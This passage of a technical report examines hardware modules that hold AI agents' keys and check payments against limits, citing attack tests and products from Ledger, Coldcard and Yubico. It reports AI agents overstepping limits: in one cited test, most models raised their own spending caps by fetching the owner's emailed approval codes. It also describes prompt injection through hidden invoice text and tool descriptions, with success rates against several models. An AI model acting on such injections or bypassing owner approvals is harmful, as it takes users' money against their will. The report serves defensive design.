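| AL3 | In a trusted execution environment that also isolates and measures the agent's code | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro Enclaves |

A service can then require, for example, AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes software. The service doesn't need to know anything about particular chips. Ganesan expects that laptops will typically reach AL2, and that cloud agents will reach AL3 if they run on suitable processors.

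A user-held module that enforces the 500 euro limit itself would also rate AL2, because the agent's host isn't isolated. So would a TPM that signs whatever the host requests. The levels describe where the key is and whether the agent's code is isolated, but not whether the host can change or bypass the user's limits. A bank that wanted to trust the module more than the TPM would also need evidence of which firmware the module runs.

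Attestation is less informative about the agent. In *Agentic AI Identity Management Needs a Hardware Root of Trust* (Perez and Lamberger, 2026), a talk at a workshop of the UN's telecommunications agency, two employees of the chip maker NXP propose releasing credentials only to "attested, uncompromised agents or runtimes". Attestation can show which program and model the host loaded. The white text changes neither, so an agent that has just read it would still pass. Perez and Lamberger also call for monitoring the agent while it runs, which might catch such a case, but that is a much harder problem than checking a certificate. (NXP sells secure elements, so it has an interest in the proposal.)

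Attestation can also weaken privacy. If a module presents the same attestation certificate to a bank, a pharmacy and a dating site, they can compare records and learn that the three accounts belong to one person, even though each account has its own key. Ganesan proposes sending services only the assurance level, which he considers a partial remedy. Whoever verifies the evidence may still see the certificate. He leaves a fuller solution to future work, possibly Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a chip prove it is genuine without revealing which chip it is.

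Some makers of security keys give a large batch of devices the same attestation key. This hides the individual user, but if someone extracts the key from one device, services can no longer trust attestations from any device in the batch.

### A record of every signature

Because the agent can't use its credentials without the authenticator, the authenticator can also keep a complete log of their use. It records each request it signs or refuses, with the agent, the person whose mandate applies, the action, its target and the outcome. A series of refused payments to an unknown account would warn the user of an attack. But an inflated payment of 480 euros to the usual supplier would look normal unless the user compared it with the invoice.

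Each record includes a hash of the one before, so nobody can alter or delete an old record without changing every hash after it. An attacker with the key that signs the records could try to recompute the whole chain. The authenticator makes this detectable by sending the latest hash with every signed request, which leaves a copy at each service, and by periodically registering the hash with an outside log. It also replaces the signing key regularly, so an attacker who steals the current key can't forge records from before that key was in use.

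Ganesan calls this tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. An administrator on the host can stop the authenticator, but that would also stop its regular signals and leave a provable gap.

### Actions that need no key

An agent can delete the user's photos from the disk or copy mail already on the host without a signature. Ganesan's design can record file edits, but it marks them as reported by the runtime because the agent's own software supplied the information.

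Services that accept only a password or a static key are a more basic problem, because the agent's side has to send the secret itself. A module that stores the password must give it to the host at each login, and malware on the host can copy it. The module could avoid this by opening the encrypted connection to the service itself and using the host only to relay data. It would then need code for web connections and for each site's login page, which conflicts with Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to verify.

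Software can reduce the exposure without removing it. Ganesan's authenticator can obtain such tokens through a broker that never shows them to the model, and it records the resulting actions at AL1 or lower. Astrix, the company that published Skverer's study, released a tool that fetches the secret from an online vault whenever an MCP server starts. This keeps the secret out of configuration files, but the running server still holds it. Skverer acknowledges that the tool doesn't limit what a secret gives access to or shorten how long it lasts.

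Private users are the most exposed to this problem. In the NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo say people commonly give agents their own passwords. A service then has trouble telling the agent from its user, so it can't apply stricter limits to the agent.

### Which services will accept such keys

Such a module is useful only where services agree to check its signatures. Ganesan tries to make this easy for them by making his authenticator work with systems they already run, including OAuth, SSH logins and the code-sharing tool git. Broad adoption probably needs common standards, and standards for agents are at an early stage.

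The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is doing the work closest to a personal module. In April 2026 it announced a working group on authentication for agents, chaired by representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Its payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is drafting specifications for purchases by agents. The payments group started from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a framework for recording what the user authorised.

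According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, agents should be able to sign in for a user without holding the user's raw credentials, and the user should be able to revoke this access. This arrangement would suit a module well but doesn't require one. In August, Fisher and Galluzzo described FIDO's work on authenticators for agents as "still in early phases". The alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that there was still no settled way to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

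NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, focuses more on companies than on private users. In February it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper whose questions include whether an agent's identity should be tied to specific hardware. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference session. The centre plans a demonstration project, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments" in November. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of AI.) NIST (2026) has made more progress on tokens in general, and in September it finalised guidelines to help organisations keep tokens from attackers.

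A working group at the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, has adopted a draft on AI agents. An earlier version, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), explains how developers can apply existing standards instead of inventing new protocols. The contributors work for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, which makes the draft more likely to be used. But Ganesan notes that the current version doesn't tie an agent's keys to a device or to a person's passkey. A bank that followed it could give each agent its own identity and still not know whether the agent's key was stored in a hardware module or in a file.

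Ganesan describes three other IETF drafts that involve hardware more directly. One, AAuth, gives each agent a key for signing every request and makes attestation optional. Another ties the agent's identity to evidence from a TPM about its model and policy. A third keeps keys in a TPM and makes them usable only while a verified user is present at the device. This requirement would stop a thief who has only the laptop from using the keys, but it would also stop the agent from paying a bill while its user is asleep.

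## Checking each request against limits set in advance

When every payment needs the module's signature, the module needs rules for which requests to sign. These rules have to be a few exact comparisons, because the module runs a small program without a language model, and often nobody is available to confirm a request. The module can check that an amount is no more than 500 euros, but not that the user would want the payment.

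### Rules the module can check exactly

Six kinds of rule meet this requirement.

| Rule | The module signs only if | What it has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | the action is on a list | the list |
| Allowed recipients | the account number is on a list | the list |
| Ceiling | the amount is no higher than a set figure | the figure |
| Quota or budget | this payment keeps the number or total for the period within a limit | a running count or total |
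| Expiry | the permission is still valid | the end date, plus a source of time |
| Payload commitment | the content has the hash that the user registered in advance | the hash |

A payload commitment is a hash of the exact content that the module may sign. The user registers it before the agent reads any untrusted material.

The whole decision fits in one formula. A request r consists of an action a, a payee p, an amount m and a hash h of the complete order. The policy contains the allowed actions A, the allowed payees L, a ceiling M for one payment, a budget B and a number of payments N for each period, and an expiry time E. The module also stores the total S and the number n of payments it has approved in the current period, and the committed hash c if there is one. At time t:

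sign(r) ⇔ a ∈ A ∧ p ∈ L ∧ 0 < m ≤ M ∧ S + m ≤ B ∧ n + 1 ≤ N ∧ t < E ∧ (no c is set ∨ h = c)

If every condition holds, the module adds m to S and 1 to n, and then signs. In the invoice case, S is 0 and m is 180, so the module raises S to 180 and signs. If the agent then requests 480 euros for the same supplier, the total would be 660 euros, so the module refuses.

Without the formula's condition 0 < m, an attacker could request a negative amount and lower the total. The module should also check the ceiling before it adds anything, because adding a very large amount could overflow the memory reserved for the total and make the total wrap around to a small number.

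Coldcard, a bitcoin hardware wallet, already checks rules of this kind on a device the user holds. According to Coldcard's *HSM Policy JSON File* (2026), a rule can contain a list of addresses, a maximum per transaction and a total per period. The device goes through the rules in order and applies the first one that fits. If a rule has no address list, the device ignores the destination, and an empty rule permits any transaction. A user who adds a rule to tighten the limits will therefore loosen them. Each rule also has its own total, so two rules of 500 euros each can permit 1,000.

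Other wallets for agents use similar rules in software. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol that runs eight checks in sequence, including a check for permitted hours and a review of the first payment to any new recipient. A request that fails any check goes to the user's device for approval.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the content an agent reads. The first rule required every recipient, web address or bank account to appear in the user's request or in the organisation's directory. The second required a matching word in the user's request before a risky action such as a deletion or a password change. Together the rules blocked 88.9% of the attackers' goals that involved a side effect, and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected.

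Ali and colleagues replayed fixed lists of tool calls instead of running a live model. They counted an attack as blocked if the rules stopped at least one of its calls, so an attacker who found a different sequence might still succeed. A payment module would also have trouble applying these rules because it would have to get the text of the user's request from the host.

The full design also requires a risk score to stay below a threshold. Part of the score comes from a classifier that estimates whether the text contains an injection. A module would do better without the classifier, because it can make kinds of errors that comparing two numbers can't.

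### What a monitor can enforce

There are rules that no monitor can enforce, however much memory or computing power it has. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen.

A safety property has to meet three conditions. Whether a run of the program is acceptable must not depend on other possible runs. Once a run breaks the rule, no later step can undo the violation. Every violation must appear after a finite number of steps. Formally, if a run σ breaks a rule G, there is a step i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation τ, also break G.

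The 500 euro limit is a safety property, because once the total exceeds 500 euros, no later payment can undo the violation. The rule "the agent will eventually pay the invoice" is not a safety property. However long the agent has delayed, it could still pay tomorrow, so a monitor can never detect that it has broken the rule.

Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an attacker runs a shop on the user's list, and the agent pays it 180.37 euros, where 37 is part of a secret. The cents might just be part of the price. To determine whether they reveal anything, the module would have to compare the payment with what the agent would have paid if the secret had been different, but it observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as signing only for an amount the user fixed in advance. Schneider notes that a stricter rule may also forbid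 harmless runs.

A monitor can't enforce a safety property if it can't control the relevant event. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failed attempt" by refusing the login, but it can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request" because it can't stop the clock when the deadline approaches. Likewise, a module can block new payees for an hour after someone enters a wrong PIN, but it can't ensure that the agent pays a bill by Friday.

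Schneider, like Anderson, assumes that the program can't alter the monitor. A separate module meets this condition, but it can observe less of what the program does. One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The module can't detect when the host reads a file, so it can't enforce this rule unless the host reports every read.

The module's restrictions therefore need to be in force before the agent starts reading. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives computer-checked proofs about this timing. He considers agents that fix a plan before they read untrusted content, and he calls such an agent secure if an injection reveals nothing that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. Three of his example agents give up the ability to send messages, each at a different point. If an agent does so after reading an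 untrusted email, an injected instruction can make it send private data first. Only the agent that gives up the ability before it opens the email is secure whatever the model does, provided that each injection causes a single call. The proofs cover leaks, not diverted payments, but a payment limit has the same problem if the user sets it only after the agent has read the invoice.

### How much a limit lets through

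If the user has set a budget of 500 euros a day but no list of payees, and notices the theft after three days, the loss is at most 1,500 euros, provided the module applies the budget to every 24-hour period. If the budget resets at midnight instead, an attacker can take 500 euros at 23:58 and another 500 at 00:01. Three days that start just before midnight span four calendar days, so the loss can reach 2,000 euros.

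If an attack lasts for time D and the budget B applies to periods of length W, the loss is at most B × ⌈D/W⌉ with a rolling window, where the brackets mean rounding up. With fixed windows, the loss is at most B × (⌈D/W⌉ + 1).

| Limits, with no list of payees | Worst loss in ten minutes | In three days | In thirty days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 euros per payment, no total | The whole balance | The whole balance | The whole balance |
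| 500 euros per calendar day | 1,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 15,500 euros |
| 500 euros in any 24 hours | 500 euros | 1,500 euros | 15,000 euros |
| 500 euros in any 24 hours and 5,000 in any 30 days | 500 euros | 1,500 euros | 5,000 euros |

A limit on the size of each payment gives almost no protection by itself, because an attacker can split a large payment into many small ones. Coldcard warns about this but notes that the limit still helps if something else slows the payments down, such as requiring a person to enter a code for each one.

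The monthly limit in the last row adds very little to the module's work and cuts the worst loss over thirty days by two thirds. Documentation from Circle, which issues a digital dollar, shows how to set these limits for an agent's wallet. Its example limits are 100 per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month.

A list of payees can protect the user more than any of these totals, but the user has to keep it up to date. Instead of listing every address, a Coldcard user can list the key of someone they trust, and the device accepts any destination that this person has signed. A bank or a business register could vouch for suppliers in this way, although an attacker who deceived or compromised it could add payees for every user who relied on it.

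A rolling window needs more memory than a fixed one. In its wallet documentation, Ripple describes a rolling limit in which each payment counts until it is older than the window. To enforce such a limit exactly, the module has to store the time and amount of every payment still in the window. It could instead store 25 hourly totals, one for the current hour and one for each of the previous 24. Some payments would then count for up to an hour too long, but the module would never permit more than 500 euros in 24 hours.

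Coldcard uses a fixed window, which starts with the first payment and can last up to three days. An attacker could start a one-day window with a tiny payment, wait until just before it ended, spend the rest of the allowance and then spend the next window's allowance. The attacker would get almost 1,000 euros within minutes, much like with the trick at midnight.

### Clocks

Every daily limit depends on the module's ability to track how much time has passed. If the host supplies the date, malware can send the module tomorrow's date to get another 500 euros, then do the same with the day after.

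A budget refills too early if the clock runs fast, and an expired permission keeps working if the host holds the clock back. A rule that time may never go backwards still allows the clock to jump forward or stop.

The safest solution is a clock inside the module with its own battery. Coldcard has no such clock and can only measure time while it is running, so an attacker might try to reset the budget by cutting the power. According to Coldcard's *HSM Security Notes* (2026), a device set to start directly in automatic signing mode prevents this by treating all allowances as already spent after a restart, so the agent has to wait a full period. A faulty cable could therefore stop the agent's payments for a day, but it wouldn't cost the user any money.

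Another Coldcard mode tells time from bitcoin, which adds a block of transactions about every ten minutes. According to Coldcard's *Single Signer Spending Policy (SSSP)*, the host writes the current block number into each transaction. The device refuses a number lower than the last one it signed, and it can require a minimum gap between payments. A dishonest host can claim a higher number, but the attacker then has to wait to collect the payment, because bitcoin normally won't accept a transaction before the block it names. The attacker could still gather signatures for weeks of future payments in a few minutes, and unplugging the device would no longer stop those payments. For bank transfers, the bank would need to check the date in a similar way.

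The user can also avoid needing a clock by approving each refill of the allowance. The module might start with 1,500 euros and, once that is spent, refuse payments until the user presses its button. Until then, an attacker can take no more than what remains of the allowance, however long the attack goes unnoticed. But a user who presses the button without checking the account lets the attacker take another 1,500 euros.

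### Restored backups

An attacker may also be able to replace the module's stored totals with older ones. Suppose the module keeps its totals in an encrypted file on an ordinary memory chip. The attacker copies the file in the morning, when the total is zero, spends 500 euros and puts the old copy back. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old file is genuine.

To detect an old copy of the file that stores the running total, the module needs a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only go up. Before each signature, the module raises the counter, then saves the new number in the file with the new total. When the module starts, it compares the two numbers. If the file's number is lower, the file is old and the module should treat the allowance as spent. A power failure after the counter goes up but before the file is saved also leaves the file with a lower number,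 so an attacker gains nothing by causing one.

Restoring the key from a backup onto a second module also raises the effective limit, because each module keeps its own total and together they permit 1,000 euros a day. While a spending policy is active, Coldcard disables backup and restore and blocks access to the words from which anyone could rebuild the key.

### What happened when Sambrook and Sovio tested the checks

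Sambrook and Sovio ran the most relevant attack tests, although their agents signed documents instead of payments. They put five layers between the agent and the key:

1. A registry lets only known agents open a session with the key store.
2. Each session has an encrypted token that contains the user's original request, the permitted tools, a quota and an expiry time. The tests allowed 15 signatures in 300 seconds.
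3. Exact checks compare the request with the permitted tools, the quota and any payload commitment. The system also marks sessions in which the agent has fetched a web page, and holds their signing requests for a person.
4. A semantic judge, a language model, decides whether the action matches the user's request.
5. The key store makes the signature and returns it without releasing the key.

In the main tests, the user asked the agent to sign a contract. Before the agent started, a trusted program registered the contract's hash using a function the agent couldn't call. The attacker then tried to make the agent sign a different file, sign another file before the contract, or reveal the private key. Sambrook and Sovio combined four such goals with three user tasks and ran each combination four times on each of three open models, for 144 trials.

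The evaluation compared the full system with two baselines. In the baseline for signing attacks, the agent used the same key store without the checks, which shows what the hardware does alone. In the baseline for key theft, the agent had access to an ordinary key file.

| Attack | Trials | Successes in the baseline | Successes with all five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different file | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 |
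| Sign another file first | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 |
| Reveal the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 |
| All attacks | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 |

The first two rows show why requests need checking. In these 108 trials, the key was already behind the hardware interface, but attackers got the signature they wanted in 18. The models also failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key in 12 attempts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong file once and revealed the key in 6 of 12 attempts.

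With 0 successes in 144 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends up to 2.6%. That upper bound may be too low because the trials repeat only twelve scenarios. The case for the commitment doesn't depend on the trials, however, because a different file has a different hash, so the comparison stops every substitution unless the code has a bug or the attacker can bypass the check.

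With the checks in place, the agents completed all 20 legitimate tasks they attempted. All 80 of Sambrook and Sovio's direct attacks on the session layer failed. They tried reusing old session keys, altering the token, replacing the user's request and exceeding the quota.

They then hid the instructions in tool descriptions. When they adapted 32 general attacks from the MCPTox benchmark to the signing tools, the attacks succeeded in 3.1% to 9.4% of baseline trials. Three attacks written for these tools succeeded in 9 of 9 trials on gpt-oss-120b and 8 of 9 on DeepSeek, but in none on Qwen. With a payload commitment, none of these attacks succeeded on any model, because the comparison works the same way wherever the instruction came from.

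### When the user can't commit in advance

Sambrook and Sovio suggest that a user could commit to an amount and a recipient before the agent reads an invoice. This would stop the inflated payment that got past the other rules. If the user orders goods for 180 euros and registers that amount and the supplier's account, the module refuses to sign a payment of 480 euros. If each commitment is valid for only one signature, the agent also cannot pay the same invoice twice.

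The user has to know the amount beforehand, which works for rent or an order with a fixed price. But people often want an agent to read an invoice because they don't know what it says. If a user asks the agent to "pay whatever is due this week", there is no amount to commit to in advance.

Sambrook and Sovio tested a similar request, to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing. Without the checks, certain attacks through tool descriptions succeeded in 86.7% of trials on gpt-oss-120b and in all trials on DeepSeek. With the checks, the system held every signature that lacked a commitment until a person approved it, and no attack succeeded.

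No person took part in these tests, however. Blocked requests timed out, and in the tests of honest work the software approved them automatically. The tests therefore show that the system waits for an answer, but not that a tired user would give the right one. The user also loses most of the convenience in this mode, because the agent can sign nothing alone. Sambrook and Sovio acknowledge that their design is little better here than a key that always requires approval.

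### Why the semantic judge failed

A language model that recognised bad requests could spare the user many of these interruptions. Sambrook and Sovio therefore tested their judge without the commitment or the human approval. In the test, the user asked for a signature on a file named contract.txt, and the attacker tried to substitute another file.

| Name of the attacker's file | Attack success without the judge | With the judge |
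|---|---|---|
| appendix_b.txt | 90.0% on both models | 0% on both models |
| contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 76.7% and 73.3% | 80.0% and 66.7% |

The judge blocked none of the 60 substitutions that used a plausible file name. It also had no effect when the user hadn't named a file, because it had nothing to compare with the request. It succeeded against a third file, budget_leak.txt, partly because it had been instructed to reject names containing words such as "leak".

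The judge failed because it wasn't given the file's contents. It received the user's request, the name of the tool, the key, and the file's name, size and the beginning of its hash. Sambrook and Sovio withheld the contents so that an attacker couldn't put instructions for the judge in them. The only informative clue left was the file name, which the attacker could influence. A stronger model than the small, local one they used would have had the same problem, because a legitimate revision of the contract might well have the same name.

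Showing the judge the contents would give it more information, but would also expose it to the same prompt injections as the agent. A judge that saw the invoice might detect that 480 euros didn't match the goods, or might be misled by a line of white text explaining the difference. The judge can still stop clumsy attacks before they reach the user, which is its only role in Sambrook and Sovio's design. They recommend against relying on it for security. The judge also adds about a second to each request.

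### Moving the checks into the device

Sambrook and Sovio ran their checks on the host and used a software key store, SoftHSM, for the attack tests. SoftHSM imitates a hardware key store but has no physical protection, and they didn't repeat the tests with a real TPM. Using SoftHSM matters little for prompt injection attacks, because the hash comparison would give the same result with either one.

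The tests do not cover an attacker who controls the kernel. Such an attacker could change the registered hash in memory or skip the comparison. The 0% result is therefore evidence that the rules are good, but not that they would still be enforced on a compromised host.

Even without such an attacker, checks that run in front of the chip are easy to bypass by mistake. Sambrook and Sovio's system also lets ordinary programs such as git use the key store without passing through the first four layers. They warn that the agent's key must never be available this way, because an agent that can run shell commands could then sign anything.

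*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes "policy-coupled signing", in which the protected hardware itself checks a request's limits, destination and deadline, and signs only if they fit the policy. Coldcard is the clearest example of a consumer device that does this. Its firmware checks the rules on the device, so a compromised host can't edit them. But it was designed for bitcoin, not for agents or bank payments, and its documentation doesn't report attack tests like Sambrook and Sovio's.

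Ledger, another maker of hardware wallets, has announced something closer to a module for agents. Its roadmap listed hardware-enforced "Agent Policies" for the third quarter of 2026, with a limit of 500 dollars a day as an example. When the company launched the first part of the roadmap in July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the policies would come in a later release.

Designs that put limits in hardware tend to leave decisions that require judgment outside the hardware. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends enforcing spending caps and approved recipients as close to the wallet as possible, while other systems and people judge whether a recipient is appropriate. *Resourced Authority* (2026) divides the work the same way for chips that run AI models. Such a chip could enforce a signed licence with a budget and expiry date while offline, but it couldn't determine whether the model's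 output had caused harm.

The designer of a module also has to decide how much it should explain when it refuses a request. Coldcard gives no reason in its spending-policy mode, so that an attacker can't learn the limits. In its automatic signing mode, it shuts down after more than 100 refusals. Ali and colleagues return the reason to the agent, which would help an honest agent whose payment was 20 euros too high. Returning the reason seems better for a personal module, because malware on the host can work out most of the limits anyway by watching which payments succeed. Shutting down after repeated refusals would also let that malware easily stop all payments.

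### Who writes and changes the rules

Even a perfect rule checker can only enforce the rules it has, and rules written by a language model can vary from one attempt to the next. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had models write rules for the same functions several times, using the setting that makes output most repeatable. On a scale up to 1, the rules' average similarity was about 0.76, and only 0.60 when compared by meaning. Gong and colleagues therefore have developers prepare and revise the rules before the agent runs. For a payment module, a model could suggest limits, but the user should see the numbers before they take effect.

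Rules for a single task can be much tighter than permanent ones. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, built a system that creates temporary permissions for each task and removes them when the task is finished. In their one demonstration, the user asked an agent to register for an app, which required a code from an email. The agent could read that email but couldn't follow the instructions hidden in it to forward the user's other mail. But with a separate hardware module, the user would have to confirm new rules on the module for every task, which might be worthwhile for a large purchase but not for a weekly grocery order.

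Limits set in advance offer little protection if an attacker can change them. Circle emails a confirmation code when a user changes a wallet's limits. An agent that answers the user's mail might be able to read that code, and an attacker could instruct it to do so with white text hidden in an invoice. *I-HITL* (2026) discusses a warning to users of an agent wallet that anyone with access to their inbox could change the spending policies, and that they should not give the agent access to it. This advice is difficult to follow for users whose agents mainly handle email.

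Coldcard avoids the problem by requiring the user to approve a new policy on the device's screen before automatic signing can start. Its developers wanted to prevent a program on the computer from installing a false policy and then stealing the money. The protection depends on the user reading the screen carefully, because a limit of 5,000 euros is easy to mistake for one of 500.

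## Showing the user what will be signed and obtaining approval

Rules set in advance spare the user most approval requests, but not all. If the supplier in the invoice case moves to a new bank, its new account isn't on the user's list, and the module has to refuse the payment or request the user's approval. To request approval, it needs a screen and a button that the host can't control. The user also has to read the screen, and that is harder to ensure than secure hardware.

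### From the request to the signature

Approval of a payment to a new account takes five steps:

1. The agent's software puts the payment into a fixed format with an account number, an amount and a currency.
2. The module parses the request itself. It rejects missing, repeated or unknown fields, because the bank might read an ambiguous order differently.
3. The module shows the payment on its trusted display, a screen that the module drives and the host can't write to. It builds the text only from the bytes it is going to sign.
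4. The user compares the display with the invoice and presses a button wired to the module.
5. The module signs the bytes it has kept in its own memory since step 2. If it fetched the order from the host again after the button press, malware could swap in a different one.

If b is the payment order and R(b) is the text on the display, the user agrees to R(b) but the bank acts on b. Two orders with different effects must therefore never produce the same text:

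effect(b) ≠ effect(b′) ⇒ R(b) ≠ R(b′)

A display that omitted the currency would break this condition, because 180 euros and 180 pounds would look the same. A display that showed only the first and last digits of the account number would also break it.

If the host controls the display, an attacker who controls the host's kernel can show the user one payment and have the module sign another. Ledger's *Don't Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) therefore rejects phones and laptops as places to approve important transactions. That conclusion is too broad, and Ledger has a commercial interest in it because it sells dedicated signing devices. If the only attack is an instruction to the agent hidden in an invoice as white text, a prompt from the phone's operating system will still show the attacker's account number correctly.

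A trusted display gives no protection if the host writes the text on it. If the module let the agent add a summary, an agent that had followed the white text might describe a payment of 480 euros as "Office chairs, 180 euros" on the one screen the user trusts. The agent's text would be dangerous even next to the correct amount, since an attacker could write "Security test: press the button to cancel". The agent can explain the payment on the phone instead.

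The button matters because an agent can often complete a digital approval by itself but cannot press a physical button. Ledger cites tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, which CoinDesk reported. In the tests, nine of ten AI models raised their own spending cap on a Circle wallet at least once by fetching the approval codes that Circle had emailed to the owner. Five of the ten also paid a simulated attacker who posed as the owner.

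### Ledger's queue of requests

Ledger's hardware wallets, which the company calls signers, use this approach for cryptocurrency. A secure element holds the keys and drives the screen. In June 2026 Ledger opened a preview of Agent Stack, a set of open-source tools that connect agents to these devices, and launched it in July. An agent can check balances and prepare a transfer by itself, but the user must press on the device to approve each transfer.

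One of the tools, the Wallet CLI, is a command-line program for an agent that works while its user is nearby with the device plugged in. A newer tool, Agent Intent, suits an agent on a remote server. The user registers the agent with the signer, and the agent then queues its proposals. The user later approves or rejects each one on the device's screen, while the agent carries on with other work.

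Ledger gives the example of an agent that finds a flight to Lisbon for under 300 dollars and drafts the payment for the user to confirm. A queue works well here if the fare is still available that evening. It works less well for an agent that buys ether after the price drops 10% in a day, which is another of Ledger's examples. The quote in Ledger's sample currency swap is valid for 30 seconds.

In a post that Ledger quotes in *Stay in control of your keys*, an early tester describes something close to the invoice case. The tester reports building an agent that pays invoices and giving it one with a swapped payout address. The agent was fooled, but the signer showed the real recipient and the tester rejected the payment. The tester knew what to look for, so this doesn't show how often an unsuspecting user would notice the swap.

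Agent Stack also includes apps for logging in to services such as GitHub and for decrypting stored secrets. In these apps, a press opens a session on the device that the agent can reuse. The user approves the login, but the device never shows what the agent does afterwards.

Several of the products that Ledger describes together are at very different stages.

| Product | Status in late November 2026 | Who approves a payment |
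|---|---|---|
| Wallet CLI and developer tools | Available, "in early development" | The user, every time |
| Agent Intent | Beta | The user, every time |
| Agent Policies | Described, but not among the available tools | Fixed rules, or the user if a payment breaks them |
| Ledger Atom, a phone-like signer | Reservations only, with delivery estimated for the second quarter of 2027 | The user |
| Ledger Enterprise | On sale to institutions | Fixed rules, or managers with signers |

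Agent Policies is the closest product to the module in this report because it would let an agent spend up to a daily limit with nobody present. Ledger missed its third-quarter target for the product, and in late October it still listed Agent Intent and Agent Policies as coming soon. A month later, Agent Intent was in beta, and Ledger advised people to connect it only to low-value accounts. Agent Policies still wasn't available in the developer documentation. At the start of December, a private buyer could get a Ledger device that requires approval for every payment, but not one that enforces a daily limit of 500 dollars.

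Ledger says that a hardware security module will enforce the rules in Agent Policies, but does not specify whether that module will be the user's own device. In Ledger Enterprise, managers use their signers to set rules in a separate module, which then signs whatever satisfies them. Ledger's *Develop with AI* describes agents that already work under such rules for institutions. If the consumer version copies this arrangement, the user will have to trust whoever runs the separate module. The agent's budget will come from a dedicated wallet, however, so even if the rules fail completely, the user should lose no more than that wallet holds.

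The Atom shows ordinary apps and approval requests on the same screen. Before the user approves something, a chip between the main processor and the display cuts the apps off from the screen and the touch panel. A strip at the top, where apps can't draw, then reads "SECURE". An app can still draw a fake approval screen below the strip and ask for the PIN, so the user has to remember to check the strip before entering it. Torpey (2026), in *Ledger Announces New Phone-Like Crypto Wallet at the Worst Possible Time*, reports a launch price of $849 and says that Ledger was still dealing with a supply-chain attack on its devices.

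### YubiKey 5.8: a touch without a screen

Yubico (2026) took a different approach with the YubiKey 5.8, which went on sale on 21 July. A YubiKey is a small security key for logging in to websites, with a touch sensor but no display. Yubico's product chief, Albert Biketi, described the new version as a way to verify "human intent" when agents carry out important tasks.

An ordinary passkey signs a structure made for logins, which contains a hash of the website's challenge and some data about the key, so it can't sign a payment order directly. Only software written for passkeys can check the signature. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* describes an extension, previewSign, that signs whatever bytes it receives without adding anything. Any program that can check a standard signature can check the result, so the same key could sign a contract, a software release or a payment.

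During set-up, the user touches the YubiKey once, and it gives out a public key P and keeps the matching private key, s. A bank can then create as many new public keys as it likes without the YubiKey. For each one, it derives a random-looking number t, calculates P + t·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, and produces a ticket from which the YubiKey can recover t. To request a signature, the user's computer sends the YubiKey the ticket and the data to be signed. Once the user touches it, the YubiKey calculates the matching private key s + t, signs once and discards that key. Nobody can tell from two such public keys that they belong to the same device, so a bank and a pharmacy can't use them to link their customer's accounts.

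The signature proves that someone touched this YubiKey when it signed these bytes, but not that the person knew what the bytes meant. The computer usually hashes the document first and sends only the hash, so the YubiKey couldn't show the amount even if it had a screen. Malware can wait until the user expects to approve 180 euros, then send the hash of an order for 480. Requiring a touch for each signature does stop malware from collecting hundreds of them overnight. But if malware displays "Something went wrong, please touch again", the user will probably touch again.

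| | Ledger signer | YubiKey 5.8 with previewSign |
|---|---|---|
| What the device receives | The transaction | Usually only a hash |
| Where the user reads the details | On the device | On the host |
| If white text changes the payee and the host is intact | The user can see the change | The user can see the change |
| If malware changes 180 to 480 | The user can see the change, if the device can decode the transaction | The user can't see the change |
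| Payments while the user is asleep | None | None |

The YubiKey's signing extension is also less finished than its launch suggests. The firmware is on general sale, but Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics* lists the extension as "Preview only", and Yubico warns developers not to use it in production. The firmware also supports Secure Payment Confirmation, a web standard in which the browser shows the payee and the amount and the key signs a record of them. The bank can then check the amount, which it can't do with a login alone, but the user still has to trust what the browser displays.

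### Bybit and blind signing

A screen on the device doesn't help if it can't show users what they are signing in a form they can understand. On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about 1.5 billion dollars in ether and related tokens from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The money was in a Safe wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that releases funds only after several people have signed. Bybit's staff signed with Ledger devices, believing they were approving a routine transfer.

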